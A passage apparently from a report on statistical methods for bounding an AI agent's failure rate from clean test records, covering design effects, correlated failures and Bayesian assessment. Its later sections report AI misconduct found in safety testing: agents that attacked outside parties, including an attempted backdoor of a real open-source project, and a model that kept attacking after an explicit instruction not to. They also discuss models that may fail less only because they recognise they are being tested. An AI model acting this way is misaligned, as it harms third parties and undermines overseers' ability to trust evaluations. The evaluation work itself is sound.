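Bay and Yearick call the design effect exact only for the average success rate. They point out that the chance that at least one attempt succeeds depends on the whole distribution of success rates across problems. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026), a paper on setting thresholds from clustered data, similarly warns that matching a variance through an effective sample size does not justify tail probabilities when observations are dependent, and that each use of them needs its own validation. Anglin's simulations provide some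 validation. For simulated classifiers with average performance of 90% and a ρ of about 0.1, a standard 95% interval based on the effective sample size contained the true value 93.0% of the time with 20 people and about 30 texts from each, and 94.7% after a further adjustment for the small number of people. But these classifiers had an error rate of about 10%, which is far from a record with no errors.

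The case of no failures needs a definition of its own. Suppose an episode of 40 correlated steps has the same chance of being clean as k independent steps with the same per-step failure rate p. Then the episode is worth k trials for the purpose of a clean record. Plant pathologists, who often inspect groups of plants and find no disease, define an effective sample size in this way. RDocumentation, a site that hosts manuals for the statistical language R, describes it as equating the "zero-term" of the binomial distribution with that of a more variable one. For rare failures, k independent steps contain a failure with probability of about kp, and the episode contains one with probability θ, so

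k = θ/p.

Since p = θb/m, k also equals m/b. But the same ρ is compatible with many values of b, and so of k, and a cautious tester needs the smallest k.

### The worst case for a given ρ

Steps are *exchangeable* if their order makes no difference to the probabilities. Bay and Yearick use a theorem of Bruno de Finetti, which says that an exchangeable sequence that could continue indefinitely behaves as if each episode had a hidden failure rate q, drawn at random, and its steps failed independently with probability q. This rate would be high for a risky task and near zero for a harmless one. The mean of q over episodes is p. Two steps of the same episode both fail with probability q², so the definition of ρ makes the mean of q² approximately ρp when failures are rare.

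An episode with hidden rate q contains a failure with probability 1 − (1 − q)^m. This expression equals q multiplied by

f(q) = 1 + (1 − q) + (1 − q)² + … + (1 − q)^(m − 1) = [1 − (1 − q)^m]/q.

To find θ/p, weight each episode by its hidden rate q, so that an episode with twice the rate counts twice. The weighted average of f(q) is then exactly θ/p. The weighted average of q is the mean of q² divided by the mean of q, which is ρ. The function f curves upwards, so by Jensen's inequality the average of f(q) is at least f of the average:

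θ/p ≥ f(ρ) = [1 − (1 − ρ)^m]/ρ.

The two sides are equal when a few episodes have a step-failure rate of about ρ and the rest have a rate of zero. This arrangement makes a clean record most likely for a given p and ρ. With 40 steps per episode and ρ = 0.1, each episode counts as 9.9 trials, the 500 episodes count as about 4,930, and the upper bound on p is 0.061%.

An agent at this bound would be dangerous in about 0.6% of episodes, or three in every 500 on average, and would fail at 10% of the steps in those episodes. With 40 steps, a dangerous episode would contain at least one failure 98.5% of the time. A clean test would therefore usually be one that included no dangerous episodes, and the probability of including none is about 5%.

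Kish's formula gives the same episode m/[1 + (m − 1)ρ], or 8.2 trials. This is below 9.9, and a short proof shows that it is never above the worst case for any m and ρ. The claim is

m/[1 + (m − 1)ρ] ≤ [1 − (1 − ρ)^m]/ρ.

At ρ = 0 both sides are m, and at ρ = 1 both are 1. In between, multiplying by ρ and subtracting both sides from 1 turns the claim into

(1 − ρ)^m ≤ (1 − ρ)/[1 + (m − 1)ρ],

and dividing by 1 − ρ leaves

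(1 − ρ)^(m − 1) ≤ 1/[1 + (m − 1)ρ].

Since (1 − ρ)(1 + ρ) = 1 − ρ² ≤ 1, we have 1 − ρ ≤ 1/(1 + ρ), so the left side is at most 1/(1 + ρ)^(m − 1). By Bernoulli's inequality, (1 + ρ)^(m − 1) is at least 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Together, these bounds prove the claim.

So for rare failures and exchangeable steps, Kish's effective sample size is safe to use in the rule of three, although the variance argument behind it does not guarantee this. It is also not overly conservative, because the worst-case effective sample size exceeds it by at most about 30%, whatever the episode length.

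The result also holds without assuming hidden rates, which matters because an agent's steps come in an order. For rare failures, the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, is the average number of failing steps per episode, with each episode weighted by its number of failing steps. The unweighted average over failing episodes is b. This weighting never lowers the average, so b is at most 1 + (m − 1)ρ, and k = m/b is at least Kish's figure.

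The two averages are equal when every failing episode has the same number of failing steps. Suppose every failing episode has exactly five harmful calls, at random points among its 40 steps. Then ρ is 4/39, and Kish's formula and direct calculation both give exactly 8 trials per episode. A tester who knows only ρ therefore cannot claim more trials than Kish's formula gives.

At the other extreme, a ρ of 0.1 can come from an agent that fails at a single step in nearly all its failing episodes and at every step in a few. Each episode then counts as up to 36.1 independent trials, and the bound on p is 0.017%. The same correlation is therefore compatible with bounds from 0.017% to 0.073%, depending on the shape of the distribution. Any positive correlation keeps the bound above 0.015%, its value for independent steps. Bay and Yearick prove that, for a given average rate, correlation always raises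 the chance of seeing no events, and that spreading the hidden rates further apart never lowers it.

### The beta-binomial model

Many analysts assume that the hidden failure rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The number of failing steps in an episode then has a beta-binomial distribution. The mean failure rate is p = α/(α + β), and the correlation is ρ = 1/(α + β + 1). If t = α + β, then t = (1 − ρ)/ρ, which is 9 when ρ is 0.1.

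Under this model, the probability that all m steps pass is a product with one factor for each step:

P(clean episode) = [1 − pt/t] × [1 − pt/(t + 1)] × … × [1 − pt/(t + m − 1)].

For small p, the logarithm of this product is −p multiplied by the sum of t/(t + i) for i from 0 to m − 1. An episode is therefore worth

k = t/t + t/(t + 1) + … + t/(t + m − 1)

trials. The terms describe how the model learns within an episode. After i clean steps, the episode is more likely to be a safe one, and the chance that the next step fails has dropped from p to pt/(t + i). With ρ = 0.1, the first step counts as a full trial, the tenth as half a trial, and the fortieth as 0.19. The 40 terms add up to 15.7.

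The table gives the number of trials that one 40-step episode is worth by each method.

| ρ | Kish's formula | Worst case for hidden rates | Beta-binomial model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 0.01 | 28.8 | 33.1 | 33.7 |
| 0.1 | 8.2 | 9.9 | 15.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.95 | 2.0 | 4.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At ρ = 0.1, the beta-binomial model gives a bound of 0.038%, about half of Kish's 0.073%. When failures are rare and correlated, the beta distribution puts most hidden rates extremely close to zero, and many of the episodes that do fail have a rate well below ρ. These episodes tend to contain one or two failing steps, while a few bad episodes contain many. The mean number of failing steps per failing episode, b, is 2.6 under this model, against 4.1 in the worst case for hidden rates and 4.9 under Kish's formula. For the same p, a smaller b means more failing episodes, which makes a clean test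 less likely and the bound lower.

The gap between the two estimates widens as episodes get longer. With ρ = 0.1, a 400-step episode would be worth 34.8 trials under the beta-binomial model but only 9.8 under Kish's formula. The beta-binomial figure has no ceiling because the model always includes some episodes with failure rates so low that only a very long run would reveal them, and each further clean step is evidence against those episodes.

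A tester who uses the beta-binomial model therefore assumes that the hidden rates have this shape, and a clean record has no failing episodes to test that assumption. Records of failures from similar agents could provide evidence. If most failing episodes contain one or two failures and a few contain many, the model may be reasonable. If failing episodes tend to look alike, for example because one faulty tool triggers the same series of mistakes each time, the beta-binomial bound will be too low. Without such evidence, Kish's formula is the safer default.

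Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian version of the model for clustered evaluations. In their simulations, it was the only method they tried whose 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time at every sample size. This test favoured the method because they generated the data from the same model and priors that it assumes. Their prior for t is a gamma distribution with mean 1, which puts the median of ρ at about 0.59. That may suit reading-comprehension questions about a shared passage. However, a clean record provides almost no evidence about whether ρ is low or high, so the prior on t would largely determine the result. A tester who applied the method to an agent would still have to justify a prior on the correlation.

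### When episodes differ in length

The formulas so far assume that every episode has m steps, but the length of an agent's episodes usually varies. Rutterford and colleagues warn that using the mean cluster size in the simple design effect understates the required sample size, and that the error grows as cluster sizes vary more. Using the largest cluster size instead may be too conservative. They recommend a correction when the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation of the cluster sizes divided by their mean) is above 0.23. For episodes that average 40 steps, that is a standard deviation of about 9 steps, which a varied set of tasks could easily exceed.

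For a clean record, the natural correction is to calculate the effective size of each episode separately and add them up:

n_eff = sum over all episodes of m_i / [1 + (m_i − 1)ρ],

where m_i is the number of steps in episode i. A clean test requires every episode to be clean, and the episodes are independent, so their probabilities multiply and their effective trials add. The proof that Kish's figure is safe applies to each episode in turn. The sum is equivalent to one of the formulas that Rutterford and colleagues list, for trials in which the analyst knows the size of every cluster.

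They also give a formula for an analyst who knows only the mean size and the coefficient of variation, CV:

design effect = 1 + [(CV² + 1) × mean size − 1]ρ.

The formula based on the mean and spread of episode lengths is useful when a developer publishes those two figures but not the full list of lengths. It applies to an estimate that weights every step equally, so long episodes inflate the variance more than necessary. The effective sample size it gives is never larger than the sum of the episodes' individual effective sample sizes.

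Suppose half of the 500 episodes have 10 steps and half have 70, so the total is still 20,000 steps and the mean is still 40. The coefficient of variation is 0.75. With ρ = 0.1, the methods compare as follows.

| Method | Effective sample size | Upper bound on p |
|---|---|---|
| Mean length for every episode | 4,082 | 0.073% |
| Sum over episodes | 3,531 | 0.085% |
| Mean and coefficient of variation | 2,797 | 0.107% |
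| Longest length for every episode | 2,532 | 0.118% |

Using the mean episode length makes the bound about 14% too low, because the extra steps in long episodes add little information. A 70-step episode has seven times as many steps as a 10-step one but counts as only 8.9 independent trials, compared with 5.3.

All four methods assume that an episode's length has nothing to do with whether it fails. If failing episodes run longer, no value of ρ between 0 and 1 corrects for this. Even setting ρ to 1 in the sum over episodes gives 500 trials and a bound of 0.6%. A tester who expects failing episodes to run longer can multiply the per-episode bound on θ by the longest permitted length divided by the mean length. This needs no value for ρ. With a mean of 40 steps and a limit of 120, it gives the 1.8% of the earlier example.

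## When one failure makes the next step likelier to fail

Kish's formula uses only the average correlation between steps and ignores their order. But a failure at step 12 of an episode probably affects step 13 more than step 30. Reliability engineers model this with a chain in which the outcome of each run of a program depends on the outcome of the previous run. If an agent's failures come in short bursts, applying the same chain to steps gives a much tighter upper bound on the failure rate than Kish's formula does. If the bursts can last indefinitely, a long clean record is very weak evidence of a low failure rate, and in one Bayesian analysis further clean runs can even lower an assessor's confidence.

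### The Klotz model

The simplest chain of this kind is a model that J. Klotz published in 1973. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2023) applies it to runs of safety-critical software. The model's two parameters are the overall failure rate, p, which is the same for every step, and the repeat-failure probability, λ, which is the probability that a step fails given that the previous step failed. Steps are independent if λ equals p. Failures cluster if λ is higher than p, and tend to alternate with successes if it is lower.

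Together, p and λ determine the probability a that a step fails after a clean step. A step can fail after a failing step, with probability pλ, or after a clean one, with probability (1 − p)a. These must add up to p, so

p = pλ + (1 − p)a, and therefore a = (1 − λ)p/(1 − p).

In a clean episode of m steps, the first step passes with probability 1 − p, and each of the others passes with probability 1 − a because its predecessor was clean:

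P(clean episode) = (1 − p)[1 − (1 − λ)p/(1 − p)]^(m − 1).

For small p, the logarithm of this is about −p[1 + (m − 1)(1 − λ)], so an episode is worth

k = 1 + (m − 1)(1 − λ)

independent trials. The first step counts as a full trial and each later step as 1 − λ of one. With λ = 0.5, a 40-step episode is worth 20.5 trials. The 500 clean episodes are then worth 10,250 trials, and the 95% upper bound on p is 0.029%, about twice the bound for independent steps.

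The factor of two is the average length of a burst. A burst continues with probability λ at each step, so it lasts 1/(1 − λ) steps on average. Goševa-Popstojanova and Trivedi derive the equivalent result for the time between failures in *Effects of Failure Correlation on Software in Operation*. If the chance of a failure after a successful run stays fixed, a correlation of r between successive runs multiplies the mean time between failures by 1 − r. They conclude that assuming independence gives optimistic estimates when failures cluster.

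### Correlation that fades and correlation that lasts

In the Klotz model, the correlation between neighbouring steps is (λ − p)/(1 − p), which is close to λ when failures are rare. Each additional step of distance multiplies the correlation by the same factor. With λ = 0.5 and rare failures, the correlation is about 0.5 between neighbours, 0.25 between steps two apart, and 0.001 between steps ten apart. When the correlation comes from a hidden rate that stays the same throughout the episode, as in the previous section, it doesn't shrink with distance, so a correlation of 0.5 between neighbours is also 0.5 between every other pair of steps.

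Two agents can therefore have the same correlation between neighbouring steps and very different patterns of failure. Suppose step 5 fails. The chance that step 15 also fails is about 50% if the correlation lasts and about 0.1% if it fades. The table compares the two cases for the running example, using Kish's formula for the case where the correlation lasts.

| Correlation between neighbouring steps | Trials per episode if it fades | Bound on p | Trials per episode if it lasts | Bound on p |
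|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 36.1 | 0.017% | 8.2 | 0.073% |
| 0.5 | 20.5 | 0.029% | 2.0 | 0.31% |
| 0.9 | 4.9 | 0.12% | 1.1 | 0.54% |
| 0.99 | 1.4 | 0.43% | 1.0 | 0.59% |

In the second row, 20.5 is the number of trials per episode when the correlation fades. When the correlation lasts, 20.5 is instead the design effect, which reduces 40 steps to 2.0 trials.

The gap widens as episodes get longer. With a correlation of 0.5 between neighboring steps, a 400-step episode is equivalent to 200.5 independent trials if the correlation fades with the distance between steps, but to at most two if it stays constant throughout the episode. In the Klotz model, a burst of failures has the same small probability, a, of starting after any clean step, so each further step tests the agent again.

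Kish's formula remains safe for a correlation that fades, provided that ρ is the average over all pairs of steps. For λ = 0.5 and 40 steps, this average is only 0.049, and the formula gives 13.8 trials, compared with 20.5 from the exact calculation. A tester who instead uses the 0.5 measured between neighbours gets 2.0 trials, which is much too cautious if the correlation fades. Treating a lasting correlation as a fading one is more dangerous, because it gives a bound of 0.029% when the evidence supports no bound lower than 0.31%.

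Correlation fades when feedback from the tools soon leads the agent to correct its mistake, which ends the burst of failures. For example, an agent might send a request to the wrong server, repeat it once with a small change, then read the second error message and correct the address. An agent whose cleanup script deletes the wrong files might notice the mistake in the next directory listing.

Correlation lasts when its cause stays in the agent's context, such as a planted instruction or a mistaken belief that the agent has permission. The failing steps then need not be consecutive. The agent may open a private file at step 6, format a table at step 7 and open another private file at step 8. Under the Klotz model, the agent would be no more likely to fail at step 8 than after any other clean step, because step 7 was harmless. For failures like these, the model probably makes clean steps look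 more informative than they are.

The chain also cannot describe an agent that passes its early steps and then fails every later one. Every step in the model has the same failure rate, so if λ is 1, a failure can never follow a clean step, and every step in an episode has the same result. Salako and Zhao acknowledge that the model does not cover failure probabilities that change over time, or dependence between runs that are far apart. When the failure probability changes, they recommend estimating the probability of future failure-free operation instead. For one episode of an agent, that is 1 − θ.

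Testers can check whether one step of memory is enough if they have records that contain failures. Goseva-Popstojanova and Hamill, in *Estimating the probability of failure when software runs are dependent*, count how often each pair of successive outcomes occurs and compare the counts with what independence predicts. If they differ, they count triples to see whether the next outcome depends only on the previous run or also on the one before it. In two of the three applications they studied, the outcome of a run depended on one or more previous runs. A clean record contains only one kind of pair, success followed by success, so testers can learn no more about λ from it than about ρ.

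### Why failures cluster in software

Software engineers found two main reasons for bursts of failures, and both have counterparts in agents. One is damage to the program's internal state, such as the corrupted variables that Strigini and Littlewood warn about. How long the burst lasts then depends on recovery. Goseva-Popstojanova and Hamill point out that it matters how much of the state the failure has affected and whether the program cleans the state before it resumes. A coding agent that hits an error usually carries on with the same context and the same half-edited files.

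The other reason is that successive inputs can stay in the *failure region*, the set of inputs that trigger a failure. Salako and Zhao give the example of a self-driving car that makes a series of mistakes after a sudden change in driving conditions. The mistakes stop when the conditions change again, even if nobody repairs the car. An agent whose task leads it into a part of a codebase that it misunderstands may similarly keep making errors until the task takes it elsewhere, even if its memory of the earlier errors has no effect.

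Programs that respond to separate requests have the same problem, because similar requests tend to arrive together. The environment can also become steadily harsher, as when an aircraft flies into worsening weather. Testers add to the clustering when they group test cases by function or follow up a failure with related tests to find its cause.

These reasons make positive correlation likely, but they don't determine λ. A damaged state can last for one step or for the rest of the episode, depending on what the agent does next.

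### Conservative Bayesian inference

Salako and Zhao treat both p and λ as unknown. A full prior for two unknown numbers is hard to write down, so they ask the assessor (the person who judges whether the system is safe enough) for only a few beliefs. They then use whichever prior consistent with those beliefs gives the lowest confidence in the target after the test. This is called conservative Bayesian inference.

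The assessor starts with an engineering goal, ε, the demanding failure rate the developers aimed for, and states a probability C that the system meets it. The assessor also states a probability φ that successive runs are positively correlated and another that they are negatively correlated, and the remaining probability is that they are independent. The assessor wants to support the claim that the failure rate is below a less demanding target, τ.

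In their first example, the system is safety software that acts only when its environment calls on it, and each call counts as one run. The assessor is 75% confident that the failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000. The target is 1 in 10,000, which would satisfy the highest safety level in the industrial standard they cite.

The worst-case prior divides the assessor's belief among a few possible systems. Good systems get the rate that makes a clean record least likely, and bad systems get the rate and correlation that make it most likely. For a clean record, the prior contains:

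- with probability C, a system that only just meets the goal, with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 100,000
- with probability φ, a system that only just misses the target, with a failure rate a shade above 1 in 10,000 and λ = 1
- with the remaining probability, 1 − C − φ, a system with the same unacceptable rate and independent runs.

The system with λ = 1 causes the trouble. Its runs either all fail or all pass, so it produces a clean record with probability 1 − τ, or 99.99%, however long the test is. After n clean runs, the confidence that the rate is below the target is approximately

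C(1 − ε)^n / [C(1 − ε)^n + (1 − C − φ)(1 − τ)^n + φ(1 − τ)].

This formula requires φ to be at most 1 − C. It does not include the probability of negative correlation. At these low rates, negative correlation hardly changes the chance of a clean record, and Salako and Zhao find that it has no noticeable effect on the result.

The table shows the example with φ = 5%, the value that *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) uses for an illustration. In the last column, one belief changes: the assessor is 75% confident that the system never fails, rather than that it fails at most once in 100,000 runs.

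| Clean runs | Confidence if runs are certainly independent | Confidence with φ = 5% | Confidence with φ = 5% if the system may be fault-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 88% | 85% | 86% |
| 20,000 | 95% | 89% | 91% |
| 36,000 | 99% | 90% | 93% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 85% | 94% |
| 200,000 | over 99.9% | 67% | 94% |
| 500,000 | over 99.9% | 9% | 94% |

### Why confidence rises and then falls

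In the third column, confidence peaks at about 90% after about 36,000 clean runs. After about 161,000 clean runs, it is lower than before the test began.

The probability that the system is good rises at first because the bad system with independent runs has only a 2.7% chance of passing 36,000 runs. By then, most of the remaining doubt concerns the bad system with λ = 1, whose outcome never changes. Further clean runs are no evidence against that system, but they are evidence against the good system, which fails once in 100,000 runs on average and has only a 14% chance of passing 200,000. A longer clean record therefore shifts probability from the good system to the bad one with λ = 1.

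An assessor may reasonably object that nobody believes good software fails exactly once in 100,000 runs. The earlier paper partly answers this objection by having the assessor state a full distribution for the failure rate, so that only the correlation remains partly specified. Salako and Zhao prove that confidence still tends to zero if φ is above zero, but how fast it falls depends heavily on the distribution. They use several beta distributions with the same mean rate, 1 in 10,000. With φ = 5% and a million clean runs, their model puts confidence below 1% for the distribution with parameters 2 and 20,000, which gives little probability to rates extremely close to zero. Confidence is still about 91% for the distribution with parameters 0.1 and 1,000, which gives such rates a lot of probability.

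The fall also depends on allowing λ to be 1. The assessor said only that the correlation might be positive, and the worst case is perfect correlation. If λ is lower, the bad system starts a burst about once every 1/[(1 − λ)τ] runs, so clean runs count against it more than against the good system if (1 − λ)τ is greater than ε. In the example, this requires λ to be below 0.9, which means that bursts last fewer than ten runs on average. If the assessor could rule out longer bursts, confidence would grow towards 100%.

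Salako and Zhao treat the fall as a reason to look for evidence from outside the test. They note that a long clean record may mean, for example, that the test cases were unusually easy or that the *test oracle*, which decides whether each outcome is correct, missed failures. More tests of the same kind would not remove these doubts, so they advise assessors to gather evidence against such explanations before relying on the record.

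The result is very sensitive to φ. In another of Salako and Zhao's examples, software passes 100,000 runs and the assessor wants a bound that holds with 99% confidence. The bound is 4.7 in 100,000 if the assessor is certain that runs are independent. It rises to 0.1, or one failure in ten runs, if the assessor gives positive correlation a probability of 0.35%.

Testing can also be futile from the start. If φ is at least 1 − C, the worst-case prior gives λ = 1 to every bad system, and clean runs never raise the assessor's confidence. With C = 75%, the threshold is φ = 25%. For the steps of an AI agent, φ should be close to 100%, because a shared task and context make some positive correlation almost certain. An assessor who treated a long agent test as one unbroken chain would therefore gain no confidence from clean steps.

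### Why confidence levels off if the system may be fault-free

If the engineering goal is perfection, the good system has a failure rate of zero and passes any number of tests. A clean record never counts against it, so confidence does not fall. It rises to a limit of

C / [C + (1 − τ)φ],

which is 94% in the table. In Salako and Zhao's own example, an assessor is 70% confident that a nuclear reactor's protection software contains no faults. With φ = 5%, the limit would be 93%. A clean record cannot distinguish software that never fails from bad software whose runs all happened to pass together, so the remaining 7% of doubt is permanent.

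They consider zero faults plausible for a protection system simple enough to analyse fully, but not for self-driving cars, which rely on imperfect machine learning. General-purpose AI agents resemble the cars. A zero failure rate may still be credible for a failure the agent has no means of committing, such as sending data over a network it isn't connected to.

A few failures can remove the limit on confidence. Suppose a fleet of self-driving cars has one fatal accident and then drives a very large number of miles without another. The record contains both outcomes, which is impossible if λ is 1, so confidence can eventually approach 100%. But each failure greatly increases the amount of testing needed, and Salako and Zhao find cases in which confidence stays at zero, for example when the failures are isolated but the assessor's belief in positive correlation is at least as strong as the belief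 that the system meets the goal. When an agent test is clean, the assessor needs some other way to rule out a burst of failures that never ends.

### What resets change

Restarting the agent limits how long a burst can last. In an unbroken chain of 20,000 steps with λ = 1, the probability of a clean record is 1 − p. A failure rate of 95% would still leave a 5% chance of a clean test, so the 95% upper bound on p is 95%. If the test is split into N independent episodes, the probability is (1 − p)^N, and 500 clean episodes give an upper bound of 0.6%. When chains break at each reset, the worst-case bound is therefore the same as if each episode were counted as a single trial.

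In the Bayesian formula, the term for the bad system with λ = 1 changes from φ(1 − τ) to φ(1 − τ)^N. Each additional clean episode is now evidence against that system, and if the agent may be fault-free, confidence grows towards 100% instead of levelling off.

If the agent may not be fault-free, resets help only when the goal is strict enough. Suppose the goal is 1 failure in 100,000 steps, the target is 1 in 10,000, and each episode has 40 steps. A bad agent that fails throughout an episode or not at all fails in 1 of every 10,000 episodes. A good agent whose failures are isolated fails in about 4 of every 10,000. The bad agent is more likely to produce a clean record, so confidence still falls eventually. Confidence grows towards 100% only if τ is greater than about mε, which here means that the goal must be more than 40 times stricter than the target. The condition on burst length is the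 same, since the reset caps a burst at 40 steps.

With a goal of 1 in 1,000,000 and the other beliefs unchanged (C = 75%, φ = 5%), 50,000 clean episodes of 40 steps raise confidence to 99.7%. If the same two million steps came in one unbroken chain, confidence would be 67%.

An assessor can avoid this condition by stating beliefs per episode. Salako and Zhao define a run as any set of actions that assessors can treat as one unit, so a whole episode qualifies. If the assessor is certain that episodes are independent, φ is zero, and λ within the episode no longer matters. Suppose an assessor is 75% confident that the agent fails in at most 1 episode in 10,000, and the target is 0.6%, as in the running example. After 500 clean episodes, confidence in the target is at least 98%. If the assessor's prior confidence was only 25%, confidence in the target is at least 86%.

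If the resets are imperfect, episodes may be correlated, just as steps are. If the assessor with 75% prior confidence also gives a 5% probability to positive correlation between episodes, the worst case is that all 500 pass or fail together. Confidence is then 92% instead of 98%, and further clean episodes cannot rule out this case.

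## Choosing a correlation value when no failure was seen

Any bound on p below 0.6% in the running example needs a figure for how failures cluster (ρ, λ or b). Testers cannot estimate one from a clean test, so they have to take it from records that do contain failures. Possible sources are minor failures in the same runs, failures of earlier model versions, deliberately harder tests, and published incidents. All of them differ from the clean test in ways that could change the figure.

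### Why every value fits a clean record

Two agents with the same θ are equally likely to pass the test, whether their failing episodes contain one harmful step or 40. For any value of ρ, λ or b, the probability of a clean record approaches 100% as p approaches zero. Comparing two correlation values by the best fit each can achieve therefore always results in a tie.

At a fixed p, a clean record favours clustered failures, the less reassuring case, over independent ones. If p is 0.015%, an agent with independent steps passes all 20,000 steps only 5% of the time, while an agent that fails for whole episodes or not at all passes them 93% of the time. A developer therefore can't cite 20,000 clean steps as evidence that failures don't cluster.

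### Estimating ρ from minor failures

An agent that did nothing harmful in 500 episodes probably still broke some small rules, for example by skipping a confirmation its instructions required. These minor failures come from the same agent, tasks and episode lengths that the bound covers, so they are the natural place to start when choosing a correlation value.

The standard estimator of ρ comes from the analysis of variance, which compares how much episodes differ from one another with how much steps differ within an episode. Let K_i be the number of failing steps in episode i. The two mean squares are

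MSB = [ΣK_i²/m − (ΣK_i)²/(Nm)] / (N − 1), between episodes, and

MSW = [ΣK_i − ΣK_i²/m] / [N(m − 1)], within episodes,

and the estimate is

ρ̂ = (MSB − MSW) / [MSB + (m − 1)MSW].

When few episodes contain a failure, this is very nearly

ρ̂ ≈ ΣK_i(K_i − 1) / [(m − 1)ΣK_i].

The simpler form shows that the estimator averages, over all failing steps, the share of the other 39 steps in the same episode that also failed.

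Subtracting MSW in the numerator removes the noise in the cluster means. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) omits this subtraction and uses the plain variance of the cluster means as the between-cluster part. The difference is small with the 64 observations per cluster in most of its experiments. With 40 independent steps per episode, its version would give a ρ of 1/41 instead of 0, which nearly doubles the bound on p.

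Suppose the 500 episodes contain 20 minor failures, with one in each of eight episodes, three in another and nine in another. The sum of K_i(K_i − 1) is 78, so ρ̂ is 78/(39 × 20), or 0.10. Kish's formula then gives a bound of 0.073%.

That estimate depends almost entirely on the episode with nine failures. Without it, ρ̂ falls to 0.014 and the bound to 0.023%. If a tester resamples the 500 episodes with replacement, 37% of the resamples omit that episode, and the 95% interval for ρ runs from 0 to about 0.16. The textbook standard error, which assumes normally distributed data, is only 0.007 because it counts all 500 episodes as informative when only 10 are. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend a standard error of at most 0.03 for their own use of the intraclass correlation. This test would easily meet that limit by the textbook formula, but that would be little evidence that the estimate is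 precise.

The other two measures of clustering are no more stable. Removing the worst episode lowers b from 2.0 to 1.2. If the failures within each episode are consecutive and none falls on an episode's last step, the estimate of λ is the fraction of failing steps that are followed by another failing step. Removing the worst episode lowers this fraction from 10/20 to 2/11.

Even a precise estimate of the correlation between minor failures may not apply to serious ones, because the two may have different causes, and the cause largely determines how long a failure lasts. An agent can repeat a formatting mistake in every message because it never notices the mistake, while a destructive command may need a rare combination of circumstances that soon passes. Serious failures could also last longer than minor ones.

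Near misses look closer to the failures that matter, but their meaning varies between models. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), UK AISI's follow-up to its July incident, divides misconduct in simulated cyber-security exercises into five stages, from investigating an outside party to attempting to deliver malicious code to it. All eight models frequently reached the first stage, but the share of runs that reached the last ranged from 0% to 60%. When they stopped short of the last stage, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles in their reasoning, while the other five mostly reasoned that going further would be harmful or outside the task. If an obstacle ended the attempt, the number of steps in the near miss understates how long the failure would have lasted, so a tester who uses near misses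 should record why each one ended.

### Earlier versions and harder tests

An earlier version of the agent may have failed often enough to give a decent count, but versions can differ greatly. In the same simulated exercises, Mythos 5 reached the final stage in 60% of runs and its successor, Mythos 5.1, in 0.3%. Anthropic also replayed the July incident, starting several models from the same point in the original record. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays and three other models did so in 0% to 13%.

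A tester can borrow a correlation even if the failure rates differ. But when the rate falls two-hundredfold, the update has probably removed the main cause of failure, and whatever causes the remaining failures may produce bursts of a different length. Järviniemi and colleagues can't confidently attribute the fall to better alignment, because Mythos 5 reasoned that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the newer Anthropic models did so much more often. If the newer model fails less only because it recognises the test, the old cause may return in real use with its old pattern, which is a reason to keep the old value of b among the candidates.

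Testers can also produce failures deliberately by giving the agent tasks that tempt or frustrate it. Järviniemi and colleagues did this with 100 simulated scenarios, each beginning with a summary of earlier failed attempts. Such tests can yield hundreds of failing episodes, but an estimate of ρ from them does not apply to a test where failures are rare, even if the agent behaves identically once it starts to fail.

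Suppose that every failing episode has exactly four failing steps out of 40, at random positions. If 60% of episodes fail, p is 6%, and two given steps both fail with probability 0.46%. The definition of ρ then gives

ρ = (0.0046 − 0.06²) / (0.06 × 0.94) = 0.018.

If only 0.6% of episodes fail, the same calculation gives ρ = 0.076. When most episodes contain failures, episodes resemble one another more, so a smaller share of the variance lies between them. A tester who took ρ = 0.018 from the hard test would get a bound of 0.026% on p, but the correct bound for this agent is 0.06%. Because b is 4 in both cases, testers should reuse b from a hard test rather than ρ.

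Hard tests can also show whether a failure continues after it has begun, which a clean record can't. Järviniemi and colleagues resumed Mythos 5 from a point just before a key harmful action in the July incident, with simulated tool results. They had edited the agent's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the people affected were real and had nothing to do with the exercise. With up to 16 such edits, the agent went ahead with the action in every sample. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. This behaviour fits a lasting cause much better than a burst that ends when the agent reads the next tool result, so the Klotz model would be a poor choice for this kind of failure.

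The researchers started the replays from a moment they chose because a severe failure followed it, and a typical failure may be easier to interrupt. Simulated tool results can also change the behaviour under study. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs of the 100 scenarios that its tool results were fabricated, and the researchers left it out of the replays because they could not trust the result.

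### A count from a real incident

The July incident itself gives a rare published count of failures per run. UK AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, so b is 1.9 if each action is one failing step. Putting b = 1.9 into p = θb/m for the running example gives

p = 0.597% × 1.9 / 40 = 0.028%,

about twice the bound for independent steps.

The average number of actions per affected run is similar for the two models involved. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took 2, in one of its 35 runs. The other five models had 44 clean runs between them. The published totals are consistent with anything from an almost even split, with one or two actions in each affected run, to nine in a single Mythos 5 run and one in each of the other eight. AISI attributes most of the cases to one sustained line of activity by one agent, so the true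 split is probably nearer the uneven end. In the most uneven case, removing the worst run would lower b to 1.1. AISI's technical report lists all the cases, and it would be worth tabulating them by run before relying on the 1.9.

The larger problem is that the unit is a catalogued action, an event that an investigator thought worth listing, and one action may take an agent many steps. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that one agent spent 34 hours on its main attempt, which presumably took more than a handful of tool calls. If each catalogued action covered five steps, b would be 9.5 and the bound on p would be 0.14%. At 21 steps per action, b would reach 40 and the bound would be back at 0.6%.

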